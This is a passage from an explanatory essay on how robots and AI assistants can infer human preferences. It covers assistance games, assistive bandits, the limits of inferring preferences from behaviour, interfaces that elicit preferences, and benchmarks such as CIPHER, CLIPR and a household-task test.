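Suppose a more careful robot gives an even chance that Ruth knows how the noise affects her, and assumes that if she doesn't, she picks between the modes at random. After she chooses the quiet mode twice, its belief that she minds the noise should be 0.71. Its belief that she knows should rise only from 0.50 to 0.55, since a person who is guessing could easily have made the same choices. The robot would learn more about whether she was guessing by checking whether it has ever run the noisy mode while she was at home.

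The calculation assumes that her guess has nothing to do with her taste. If she picked quiet mode because she can't stand her vacuum cleaner, her choice would be some evidence that she minds noise, though weaker evidence than if she had chosen after hearing the robot.

### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as though she were alone. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two faults with this as a way to build a helpful machine. First, the robot adopts the person's reward as its own, so if it learns from watching Ruth that coffee is rewarding, it will want coffee for itself instead of fetching her some. Giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising her reward easily fixes this. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible does not teach the robot very well. A good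 teacher would show it where the spare coffee is and let it try the machine, even if the first cup turned out badly.

They therefore described the situation as a game for two players, the assistance game. At the start, chance picks a parameter $\theta$ that fixes what the person wants. The person sees $\theta$, while the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. On every turn, both players see the state of the world $s_t$, act, and see what the other did. The two have a single score,

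$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action, $a^R_t$ is the robot's, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot can raise its score only by giving the person what she wants, so it has a reason to learn. She has a reason to teach it, because its mistakes cost her too.

In the paper's example, a person makes paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes more. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 start out equally likely. She can make two items, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. The robot infers that she prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total value of $92 \times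 0.52 \approx 47.8$. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.04 less. But if the robot takes this to mean she hardly cares which it makes, it will make 50 of each, bringing the total to 51.

So the best behaviour for a person on her own is not always best when she has a robot, because it also matters how the robot interprets her. Making one of each signals a weak preference only if she would have made two of a kind to signal a strong one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the robot can infer from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

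For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the robot has to plan for everything the person might want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made these games easier to solve by proving that the robot needs to remember only the current state of the world and its belief about $\theta$. In 2018 *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used a faster method to solve a cooking game with several possible recipes. The person and robot did better when the person chose ingredients partly to signal the recipe than when the robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

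*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier games had fewer than 20. An assistant trained with a standard learning method lost points for wrong guesses, so it learned to build almost nothing. The paper's method learned to predict the goal separately from deciding what to do. A simulated person needed 245 actions to build alone and 179 with the new assistant, which built about a quarter of the house.

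Real people also built the same house several times with different helpers. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how the new assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

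*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant decides when a question is worth asking. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In the long run, the pair's average reward is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

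In all this work the person knows what she wants. The builders in Minecraft could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house. In the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, a person's preference may differ from one round to the next, but she sees it each time before she acts. All of her preferences must also be fixed before play begins. If later preferences can depend on what the assistant does, there are fundamental limits on how well any method can learn to help. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the bookcase, because Ruth's preference depends partly on which pictures the robot shows her.

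Assistance games therefore deal with preferences that a person knows but hasn't stated. Modeling a preference the person hasn't yet discovered would require hiding $\theta$ from both players. In a note to *Human Compatible*, Russell says a next step is to drop the assumption that people know their own reward function.

### Helping someone who is still learning

A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The player has to divide a limited number of pulls between trying machines and using the one that looks best. Ruth's choice between desserts has the same form. In Cyert and DeGroot's adaptive utility, a person learns her own tastes in this way by herself. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adds a helper that cannot tell how much she enjoys anything.

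In each round, Ruth asks for a dessert based on what she has eaten so far and how much she liked it. The robot sees her request and serves either that dessert or a different one. She then eats it and finds out how good it was. The robot never sees her enjoyment, so it can learn about her taste only from her requests. Chan and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is the total enjoyment she loses compared with having the best dessert every time.

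They first considered a person who already knows her tastes but sometimes asks for the wrong thing. The robot can simply serve whatever she has requested most often. If she requests option $i$ a fraction $f_i$ of the time, and its average value is $\mu_i$, her total expected regret is at most

$$\sum_{i \neq *} \frac{\mu_* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}$$

where the star marks the best option. Suppose there are two desserts, one worth a point more than the other, and she asks for the better one 60% of the time. Her total loss is then at most about 50 points, even if she eats dessert forever. When the person has to learn her tastes, no method can keep the total below a fixed limit, because she always needs to make an occasional check.

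The same simple robot can fail badly with a learner. Suppose Ruth always asks for the dessert with the best average so far. She knows what her usual one is worth, tries bitter melon on a bad evening, and goes back to the usual. Chan and colleagues prove that once such a person requests the familiar option and the robot serves it in the same round, the person will keep requesting it and the robot will keep serving it, even if the other option is better. The robot repeats the noisy-mode mistake by taking Ruth's requests as evidence of a preference when she is only avoiding something she has hardly tried.

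A robot that allows for learning can do better. It serves every dessert from time to time, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise serves whatever she has requested most. Her averages become accurate because she keeps tasting everything. In the long run, the share of evenings when she gets a worse dessert falls to zero, as long as she requests the one with the best average more often than any other. But this robot sometimes serves her desserts she did not ask for, and the model includes no penalty for that because it counts only enjoyment. In a real kitchen, the robot could suggest the melon and let her refuse.

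Chan and colleagues also found that a person who learns badly can be easier to help. Suppose each dessert is either a pleasure or a disappointment on a given evening. Ruth asks for the same one again after a pleasure and picks another at random after a disappointment. On her own she would do poorly, because she would abandon her favourite after a single bad evening. But the robot can always tell whether she enjoyed yesterday's dessert by checking whether she asks for it again today. It can then use the best known learning method on her behalf, and do as well as if it could observe her enjoyment directly.

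A further theorem sets a minimum on how much her requests must reveal. If there are $N$ options and the robot is to serve a worse one with probability at most $f$, her requests must carry at least

$$(1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

bits of information about which option is best, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With 16 desserts and a 10% chance of error, that is 2.6 bits. No amount of computing power makes up for requests that reveal less.

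To check these results, Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four options. The table shows how much total reward changes when a robot helps simulated people who learn in different ways.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually repeats the best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a pleasure, switches after a disappointment | +3.75 | −1.97 |
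| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly perfect learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that assumed the person knew their own tastes left them worse off than having no robot. Another test examined what a robot would infer about the person's tastes from watching five choices. For three of the five kinds of learner, a robot that made the same assumption gave the true tastes a lower probability after watching than before.

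A robot could also do harm if it modelled the wrong kind of learning. A robot trained to help the nearly perfect learner made most of the other learners worse off. A robot trained on people who usually repeat the option that has done best so far was safer, because it helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) later adapted the model to people who avoid risk.

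When the robot had to choose each time between acting and letting the person act, it settled into three stages. It first tried options so that the person could learn what they were like, then watched what she chose, and finally kept to the option she seemed to like best. A robot trained on people who know their tastes skipped the first stage.

### Real people at the slot machines

Chan and colleagues used computer programs to simulate all the people in their experiments, which they list as a limitation. Some of the same researchers had tested real people in an earlier study. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines for 30 pulls at a time, with a bonus for doing well. In the assisted games, each person said which machine they wanted, saw a program's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Unlike Chan's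 robot, the programs had access to the payouts and could not overrule the person.

People playing alone had an average regret of 23 points, about the same as the two best programs (23 and 22). Yet people who worked with the second program did about six points better than those who worked with the first, and better than either people or the program did alone. The second program explored less as the game went on, much as some players did. People immediately switched to a suggested machine only about once in 30 pulls, and the suggestions mostly affected which machines they tried later.

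This means a suggestion from a robot like Ruth's can be useful even if she turns it down. If the robot mentions the melon and she has the usual, she may still ask for melon next week. But the slot machines scored everyone in the same points, so players were learning about the machines and not about their own tastes. They could also see exactly how many points they got after each pull, whereas one taste of melon may leave Ruth unsure. The study shows how people explore with a helper, but it can't show whether Chan's robot would work out what they enjoy.

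### What a learner's choices reveal

Chan's robot has to act while the person is learning. A simpler problem is to infer what a learner likes just by watching her. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that a learner can reveal more than an expert. If Ruth always orders her favourite dessert, the robot learns only that the others are worse. If it watches her try all of them, it can also estimate how much worse they are, because she will give up quickly on a terrible one and keep going back to one that is nearly as good as her favourite.

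There are limits to this. If values run from 0 to 1 and she tries a dessert $n$ times, then in the worst case the robot's average error about it is at least

$$\frac{1}{16\sqrt{n}}$$

To halve this minimum, she has to try the dessert four times as often. A good learner soon stops trying bad options, so the robot can find out less about what she rejects the better she is at learning. The robot also has to know how she learns. Suppose she tries desserts at random for a month and then always has the one she liked best. She has learned sensibly, but her choices during that month don't depend on her enjoyment, so the robot can't use them to work out how much she liked the others.

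Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what a robot can learn about a person's preferences without knowing exactly how she learns. If it knows only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, it can identify her best option but cannot be sure of anything more. Someone who orders sorbet every night may love sorbet and hate every other dessert, or she may like all desserts equally.

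The robot can learn much more if her choices gradually settle into the noisy-rational pattern. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and over a long period Ruth picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%. The gap between thrillers and comedies is then $\ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69$ points, and the gap between comedies and westerns is $\ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10$. Her early experiments distort these percentages, but less and less as she watches more films. The robot can infer these gaps only because she keeps making mistakes, since it would learn nothing about comedies and westerns if she only ever watched thrillers.

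This result requires her estimate of every option to become accurate over time, which may not happen with real people. Many players in Delaney and colleagues' fruit game kept underrating fruits they had never tried. A robot that applied the percentages to such a player would treat the player's mistaken opinions as tastes.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives a method for estimating how much better or worse a learner currently believes each option to be. The method requires a good estimate of how likely she is to pick each option, and it works only while she is still exploring. Once she picks the same option nearly every time, a very small error in an estimated probability produces a large error in the estimated belief, because many different beliefs lead to the same behaviour.

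This more accurately describes what a robot can learn from Ruth's choices. Her refusals of durian, like her instruction never to serve it, show how she expects to react to eating it. The robot should keep that expectation separate from any estimate of how she would actually react. It can use the first to predict what she will order and the second to help decide whether to suggest a spoonful.

### Preferences and mistakes

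Every method so far assumes something about how people turn preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a robot cannot do without such an assumption, however much behaviour it observes. They write a person's behaviour as

$$\pi = p(R)$$

where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, meaning everything that leads from what she wants to what she does, including her biases and mistakes. The robot sees only $\pi$, and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

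Suppose Ruth has heard both modes and always picks the quiet one. She might prefer quiet and choose what she prefers, prefer noise and always choose the opposite of what she wants, or have no preference and be following a habit. All three explanations fit her choices perfectly. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does there. The problem remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the robot already knows what she would do in every possible situation. A robot that picks the wrong explanation can do a lot of harm. If it accepted the second one, it would run noisy mode all day, believing it was correcting her mistake.

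Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and found that choosing the simplest doesn't solve the problem. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that she wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake, and another is that she wants nothing. The explanation that she always does the opposite of what she wants is hardly longer than the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

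The sensible explanation is probably one of the longer ones. It would have to describe each of her biases precisely, including how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she would pay for wine and why it shifts the price of chocolate more. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture, and their measure of simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. Even without the conjecture, the argument about minus signs shows that nobody can tell a person's preferences from their exact opposite by simplicity alone.

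A robot therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. The noisy-rational model is one. If $\beta$ is above zero, people choose better options more often, which rules out someone who always does the opposite of what she wants. But the model treats mistakes as random, so if someone keeps making the same mistake, the robot will infer that she wants the result.

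Another approach is to model particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that estimate a person's preferences along with how short-sightedly she plans, or how heavily she discounts the future. This works for biases that researchers have thought to include. A more flexible method starts from the noisy-rational model and adjusts it to fit what a person actually does, assuming she is not too far from rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. They also point out that people judge one another's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since people face the same problem as the robot, they must share some assumptions that did not come from observation alone, and researchers could try to identify these and build them into the robot.

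The theorem still leaves room for inference, because even weak assumptions exclude the strangest explanations, such as Ruth always doing the opposite of what she wants. The theorem matters more when two explanations are both reasonable. Whether Ruth was guessing about the noisy mode is a question about her planner, and the robot can get evidence from outside her choices by finding out whether she has ever heard that mode. The inherited china is harder, because Ruth wanted a higher price for it once it was on her shelf. If a buyer offers something between her old price and her new one, a robot that treats attachment to possessions as a bias would sell, and one that treats it as part of what she values would refuse. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so somebody has to decide which assumption the robot should make.

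## Experiments that draw out preferences by showing options

A robot that just watches Ruth can learn only from the choices she happens to face. It may learn more by deciding what to show her. Since the 1990s, researchers have built software that shows people sample flights, flats, emails or test cases and learns from their reactions.

People's reactions to the options they are shown are hard to interpret. Suppose Ruth sees a photograph of a kitchen with a window seat and says she wants a window seat. Her preference could be unstated, undiscovered or constructed, and the software would record the same request in all three cases.

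### Criticising sample flats

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) points out that a questionnaire about requirements can mislead the software as well as tire the user. Suppose a form asks a student who wants to rent near a university whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She doesn't care which, but she may tick "apartment" because she wants somewhere unfurnished and assumes that apartments usually are. The software will then pass over an unfurnished studio that would have suited her better.

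Their alternative is example-critiquing, in which the software shows a few flats and the student says what is wrong with them. The software adds each criticism to a list of her preferences, then shows the flats that fit the list best. She can mention any feature in any order, and never has to answer a question she has no opinion on.

However, people tend to criticise only what the samples make them notice. Someone who sees ten laptops that all weigh about three kilograms may never say that she would like a lighter one. Viappiani and his colleagues therefore show suggestions alongside the best matches. A good suggestion is an option with a high chance of becoming the best match if the user also has a preference she hasn't stated.

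Suppose there are seven flats, and the student has said only that she wants a low rent. She would also like somewhere unfurnished and less than ten minutes from the university. Flat D would suit her best.

| Flat | Rent in francs | Type | Minutes away | Furnished | Score as a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes | Already the best match |
| B | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes | 0.125 |
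| C | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No | 0.451 |
| D | 600 | Studio | 5 | No | 0.494 |
| E | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No | 0 |
| F | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes | 0.025 |
| G | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No | 0 |

One flat beats another if it is at least as good on every preference the student has stated and better on at least one. A flat that others now beat can catch up only if it does better on some new preference than all of them, and no worse than any flat it ties with. The software scores each flat $o$ by the chance of this happening:

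$$F(o) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - P_i\,\delta_i(o)\bigr)$$

The product runs over the features she has not mentioned. $P_i$ is the chance that she cares about feature $i$, and $\delta_i(o)$ is the chance that, if she does, her preference favors flat $o$ over every flat that now beats it.

Only A and B beat flat D, because they are cheaper. The example sets every $P_i$ to 0.5. It also gives D a 0.5 chance of winning on type and the same chance on furnishing, since A and B are both furnished rooms. For distance, the software assumes that half the people who care want to be nearer than some limit. D is 12 minutes nearer than A, and the flats' distances span 30 minutes, so the chance is $0.5 \times 12/30 = 0.2$. The score is then

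$$1 - (1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.25)(1 - 0.1) = 0.494$$

Because there are three types of accommodation, a third might be a better guess for type than a half, but D would still come first. Flat E scores zero because anything the student might like about it is available for less. A tool that aimed for variety would suggest E, since it differs from A in every respect. An early travel planner showed extremes, the first and last flights of the day. A tool that did the same with flats might suggest F because it is the nearest, though F is furnished and costs 100 francs more than D.

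In simulations with 200 options, this rule drew out more than 90% of hidden preferences, compared with 54% for variety and 22% for extremes. But the simulated people behaved exactly as the rule assumes, mentioning a hidden preference whenever doing so would make a suggestion the best option.

A better test used real people, 63 students looking for housing in the winter of 2004–2005. Each used one of two versions of a website, and both groups went through about three rounds of criticism. Students who saw only the best matches added an average of 0.64 preferences to their initial ones, while those who also saw suggestions added 1.46.

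In a second study, 40 students searched with one version and then the other. They then read all 100 flats and said which was best for them. The table shows how many had already found that flat while searching.

| Order of the two versions | After the first search | After the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with them | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without them | 72% | 67% |

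The fairest comparison is between people's first searches, because everyone had some practice by the second. There, suggestions raised the share of people who found their best flat from 45% to 72%, and people did not take longer to search.

It is less clear why suggestions helped people make better choices. People stated about one more preference when they saw suggestions, but a test of whether this explained the improvement was inconclusive. Viappiani and colleagues think suggestions also led people to state better preferences. A simpler possibility is that a more varied set of flats was more likely to include the right one.

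The study also leaves open whether the suggestions reminded students of what they wanted or changed it. The selection rule treats preferences as hidden, but elsewhere the same paper describes people as constructing them while they learn what is available. Students who began without suggestions first chose flats costing 587 francs on average, then flats costing 613 francs once they had suggestions. The researchers take this as a sign that the students liked the second flat more. But a student who has just seen a flat with a private bathroom may have started to want one. Reading all 100 advertisements would not reveal this, because the students read them after they had seen the suggestions, so a preference created by a suggestion would have been counted as a success.

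Nobody moved into a flat, either, so like the people who chose between rental homes on a screen, the students were judging only descriptions.

### Questions from a language model

Example-critiquing needs a catalogue that lists the same features for every item. No such catalogue exists for when Ruth would want her robot to interrupt her, or which news stories she would enjoy. Language models made it possible to invent samples and questions for almost any subject.

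Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 and 388 people. Each person had five minutes to convey what articles they liked to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what they thought a valid email address looked like. Some wrote a description of their preferences by themselves, as most people do when they instruct a chatbot. Others answered yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, answered open questions from it, or judged borderline cases it made up, such as stealing bread from a large company that would never notice. For the articles, two more groups judged real headlines from a large collection.

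Everyone then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had said or written earlier. Its yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three tasks, although the result for stealing bread may have been due to chance. Across all the formats, GPT-4's questions and cases did better than people's own descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven if speed also counted. People found answering GPT-4 no more tiring than writing their own descriptions, and often less tiring.

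GPT-4 predicted people's answers about email addresses slightly better without their written descriptions than with them. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". This looks like an unstated preference, since anyone who has seen a university address would probably have allowed ".edu" if asked.

People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. Those who had described their taste in articles rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, but at 3.9 after seeing the test articles. Among those who had described their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. If Ruth says she has told the robot everything that matters, she may be sincere but wrong.

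Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. They compared people who had answered questions with people who had written a description, and found no difference in how many said yes to each test case. So the questions probably did not push everyone in the same direction. But GPT-4 asked each person different questions, and could have pushed some people towards yes and others towards no without changing the totals. The test cases could also have formed preferences, and the comparison would not show this because every group saw the same cases.

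### Standards that change during grading

Ruth might find it easier to judge a particular summary than to say what makes a summary good. Software developers face this problem when they write tests for a language model's output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers use a tool called EvalGen to create such tests. A language model had picked out the names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria for judging the results. The developers could edit these criteria, and they marked a sample of the results as good or bad. The tool then chose automatic tests that agreed with their marks.

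The developers needed criteria to mark the results, but marking led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of mistake. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them began by rejecting any result that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether "Nike" should count when the tweet had only the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

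Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new mistake could easily be remembering a preference they hadn't stated. It is less clear why the two developers relaxed the rule about proper nouns. They may always have been willing to tolerate a few slips and only found out when they saw some, or they may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. This study had only one group, but researchers could test which explanation is right by adapting the two-group test for bitter melon, showing one group a good model's results first and the other a bad model's.

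One developer twice marked a result as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, which would mislead any software that treated the marks as a record of taste. The students did something similar when they priced the noises.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the developers were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to judges refining legal standards as new cases come in. This is plausible but goes beyond their evidence, since each developer took part in only one session of about an hour. Most were also working on a task the researchers had supplied. Someone who has never thought about extracting names from tweets is likely to make up standards as she goes, but she might have firmer ones for a product she had worked on for years.

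Under either explanation, a household robot should show Ruth a few finished results before asking her for rules, and let her change her earlier marks.

### Learning from corrected drafts

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts anyway, so the assistant can learn their preferences from these edits without asking anything. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024), presented at NeurIPS, describes a method for this called CIPHER.

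Suppose Ruth asks for an email to her sister. CIPHER finds the most similar things it has written for her before, along with its notes on what she seemed to want each time. It combines the notes and writes a draft, which Ruth edits. If she changes more than a little, a language model works out what preference would explain her changes, such as "informal, with no sign-off", and CIPHER adds this to its notes. Ruth can read the notes and correct them. The aim is to keep her total editing as low as possible:

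$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta(y_t, y_t')$$

Here $y_t$ is the draft in round $t$, $y_t'$ is her corrected version, and $\Delta$ is the number of words or parts of words she inserted, deleted or replaced.

Across 200 rounds of writing summaries or emails, CIPHER's drafts needed less editing than those of the methods Gao and colleagues compared it with, and its notes resembled the true preferences. But the editor was GPT-4, following preferences that the researchers had written in advance, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and questions and answers for film reviews. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know all their preferences and that these can change over time, but GPT-4 was given a complete set that stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that CIPHER can recover unstated preferences from edits, but doesn't test how it handles preferences that people are unaware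 of or that change.

Real edits would be harder to interpret. If Ruth changes little or nothing, CIPHER records that its guess about her preference was right, but she may have been in a hurry or thought the draft was good enough to send. She might also get used to the assistant's style and stop correcting things she would once have disliked, which would look like successful learning.

### Turning a conversation into rules

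All three systems used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The studies' observations of how people behaved should stay relevant for longer. Someone who forgets about ".edu" will forget it whichever model she uses, although a better model may prompt her about it.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, retested CIPHER and the 2023 question-asking method with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They compared both with their own system, CLIPR, which has a short conversation with a person and turns it into a numbered list of rules.

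CLIPR starts with some sample requests and several possible responses to each, without being told which response the person would prefer. If some of the drinks in the samples are hot and others cold, and the person has said nothing about temperature, it asks. After a few answers it writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". It then acts on the rules and keeps track of how often the person accepts its decisions. It considers asking another question only if

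$$\mu - a > \alpha\sigma$$

where $a$ is its accuracy on the latest batch of decisions, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of its accuracy so far, and $\alpha$ sets how large a drop it will ignore. With an average of 85%, a standard deviation of 4 points and $\alpha = 1.5$, Ruth's robot would look into any batch below 79%. It adopts a revised rule only if the new list would have done at least as well as the old one on the decisions it has made since the last revision.

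On a kitchen benchmark with simulated people, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the better version of CIPHER and 64% for the 2023 method. It also made up to 96% fewer language model calls than CIPHER. Rules that one model wrote often worked for another, so Ruth might be able to keep her rules when she replaced her robot.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried all three methods. CLIPR and the 2023 method each asked them up to five questions at the start. The systems had to choose actions in 55 situations, of which 14 resembled the samples and 41 differed, for example by involving new objects or taking place outside the kitchen.

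| Situations | CLIPR | Questions only (2023 method) | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the samples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Different from the samples | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

Every method did better in the unfamiliar situations, probably because these were easier. In a separate test with simulated people, a model that knew nothing about the person chose correctly in 79% of the unfamiliar situations and 55% of the similar ones. The similar situations are therefore a better test of how well a method learns preferences, and CLIPR was clearly ahead in them. In the unfamiliar situations, its two-point lead over the 2023 method could easily be due to chance.

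Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. Their agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had not made. The evidence would be more convincing if people could tell their own rules from a stranger's.

Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable, and they scored all three methods against a fixed set of preferences. This kept changes of mind from affecting the comparison, but it also means the study cannot show whether the questions formed any preferences. CLIPR's check on new rules depends on the same assumption. When a simulated person gave deliberately misleading answers, the check blocked 25 of the 33 changes that CLIPR proposed, but it might also block a good change. If Ruth stops liking cold drinks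 after a year of asking for them, a rule in favour of hot ones would fit the past year's decisions poorly, and CLIPR would reject it.

CLIPR could also miss a preference that none of its samples bring up. The system in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has a way to notice such gaps. It keeps a list of goals the person might have and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each. For each goal, it has a language model play someone with that goal and calculates how likely that character would be to say what the real person said. One entry on the list is always "no particular goal". Suppose Ruth asks for "something refreshing" and the only other entries are cocoa and noodles. Her words fit "no particular goal" best, which is a sign that the list is missing something, so the system adds new goals. So far the method has helped only people simulated by language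 models.

Simulated people are inexpensive and will answer any number of questions, but they can make these methods look better than they are. CLIPR's simulated person was given a complete list of preferences and told not to invent others. If CLIPR asked about something that wasn't on the list, the simulated person had to say that it didn't mind. Real people often state a preference anyway. If CLIPR asked Ruth whether she wanted her books arranged by subject or by size, she would probably pick one to be helpful, and CLIPR would save a rule based on her answer.

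## Tests of robots that learn what a person prefers

A household robot may fail to infer what Ruth wants, or it may infer it correctly and still do the job badly. If she finds an unwashed apple on the table, she cannot tell which mistake the robot made. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a large set of simulated household tasks that distinguishes between these mistakes.

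### Learning from three demonstrations

The tasks take place in 50 virtual scenes, such as kitchens, offices and grocery shops, and involve 290 preferences. Of these, 75 concern how to perform a single action, such as whether to fill a glass completely or halfway. Another 135 concern where things go and how to handle them, and 80 concern the order in which to do jobs.

Each of the 5,000 test cases begins with three demonstrations of a simulated person doing chores, with no label for the preference they reveal. An AI model then receives a vague order, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene. The demonstrations can show several habits at once, so the model also has to work out which one applies to the order.

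Xu and colleagues scored each plan by its edit distance, the number of steps someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the correct plan. Suppose Ruth always washes fruit. The correct plan is to go to the apple, pick it up, go to the sink, wash it, go to the table and put it down. A robot that takes the apple straight to the table leaves out two steps, so its plan has an edit distance of 2.

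The main experiments covered the rules about order and the rules about placing and handling things. The table shows the average error for two of the models. GPT-5.5 received the demonstrations as a written log, and Gemini-3.1-Pro as video.

| What the model had to go on | GPT-5.5, placing and handling | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini-3.1-Pro, placing and handling | Gemini-3.1-Pro, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
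| Demonstrations only | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| Demonstrations, after first putting the preference into words | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| The correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |

The correct plans averaged 15.8 steps for placing and handling tasks and 35.9 for order tasks. Working from the demonstrations alone, GPT-5.5 therefore made about 38 errors per 100 steps on placing and handling and 61 on order. Putting the preference into words reduced these rates to 15 and 35.

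For example, after watching someone wash fruit before cutting it, Gemini often went straight to the cutting. It was much more likely to turn on the tap if it had first written that the person goes to the sink before using the knife. Ruth could also read and correct such a sentence, as she could with CLIPR's rules.

Much of the improvement came from telling the models to look for a preference. The prompt for planning from demonstrations alone did not mention preferences. When Xu and colleagues asked models to think about the preference but write only the plan, the models did much better. They improved further when they also wrote the preference down, and this gain was largest for rules about order.

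Xu and colleagues conclude that models struggle much more to learn preferences than to plan around them. This is clearly right for preferences about placing and handling, where GPT-5.5 made almost no errors once it knew the rule. It is only partly right for preferences about order. GPT-5.5's error was 12.48 after it had put the preference into words, and would still have been 9.77 if it had known the correct rule, so most of the error came from poor planning.

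Some of the models' success also came from general knowledge of what most people do. GPT-5.5 named the correct rule for placing and handling in 92% of cases with demonstrations and 82% without. For rules about order, it was correct in 78% of cases with demonstrations and 19% without. Its results on order are therefore much better evidence that it had learned something about a particular person.

Models that watched video also lost more accuracy when the test took place in a new room. Gemini identified 68% of the rules about order when the demonstrations and the test took place in the same room, and 52% when they did not. GPT-5.5, which read written logs, fell only from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues think the video models had partly associated the preference with the room. That is plausible, but the gap could also come from other differences between the models, because none was tested with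 both video and written logs.

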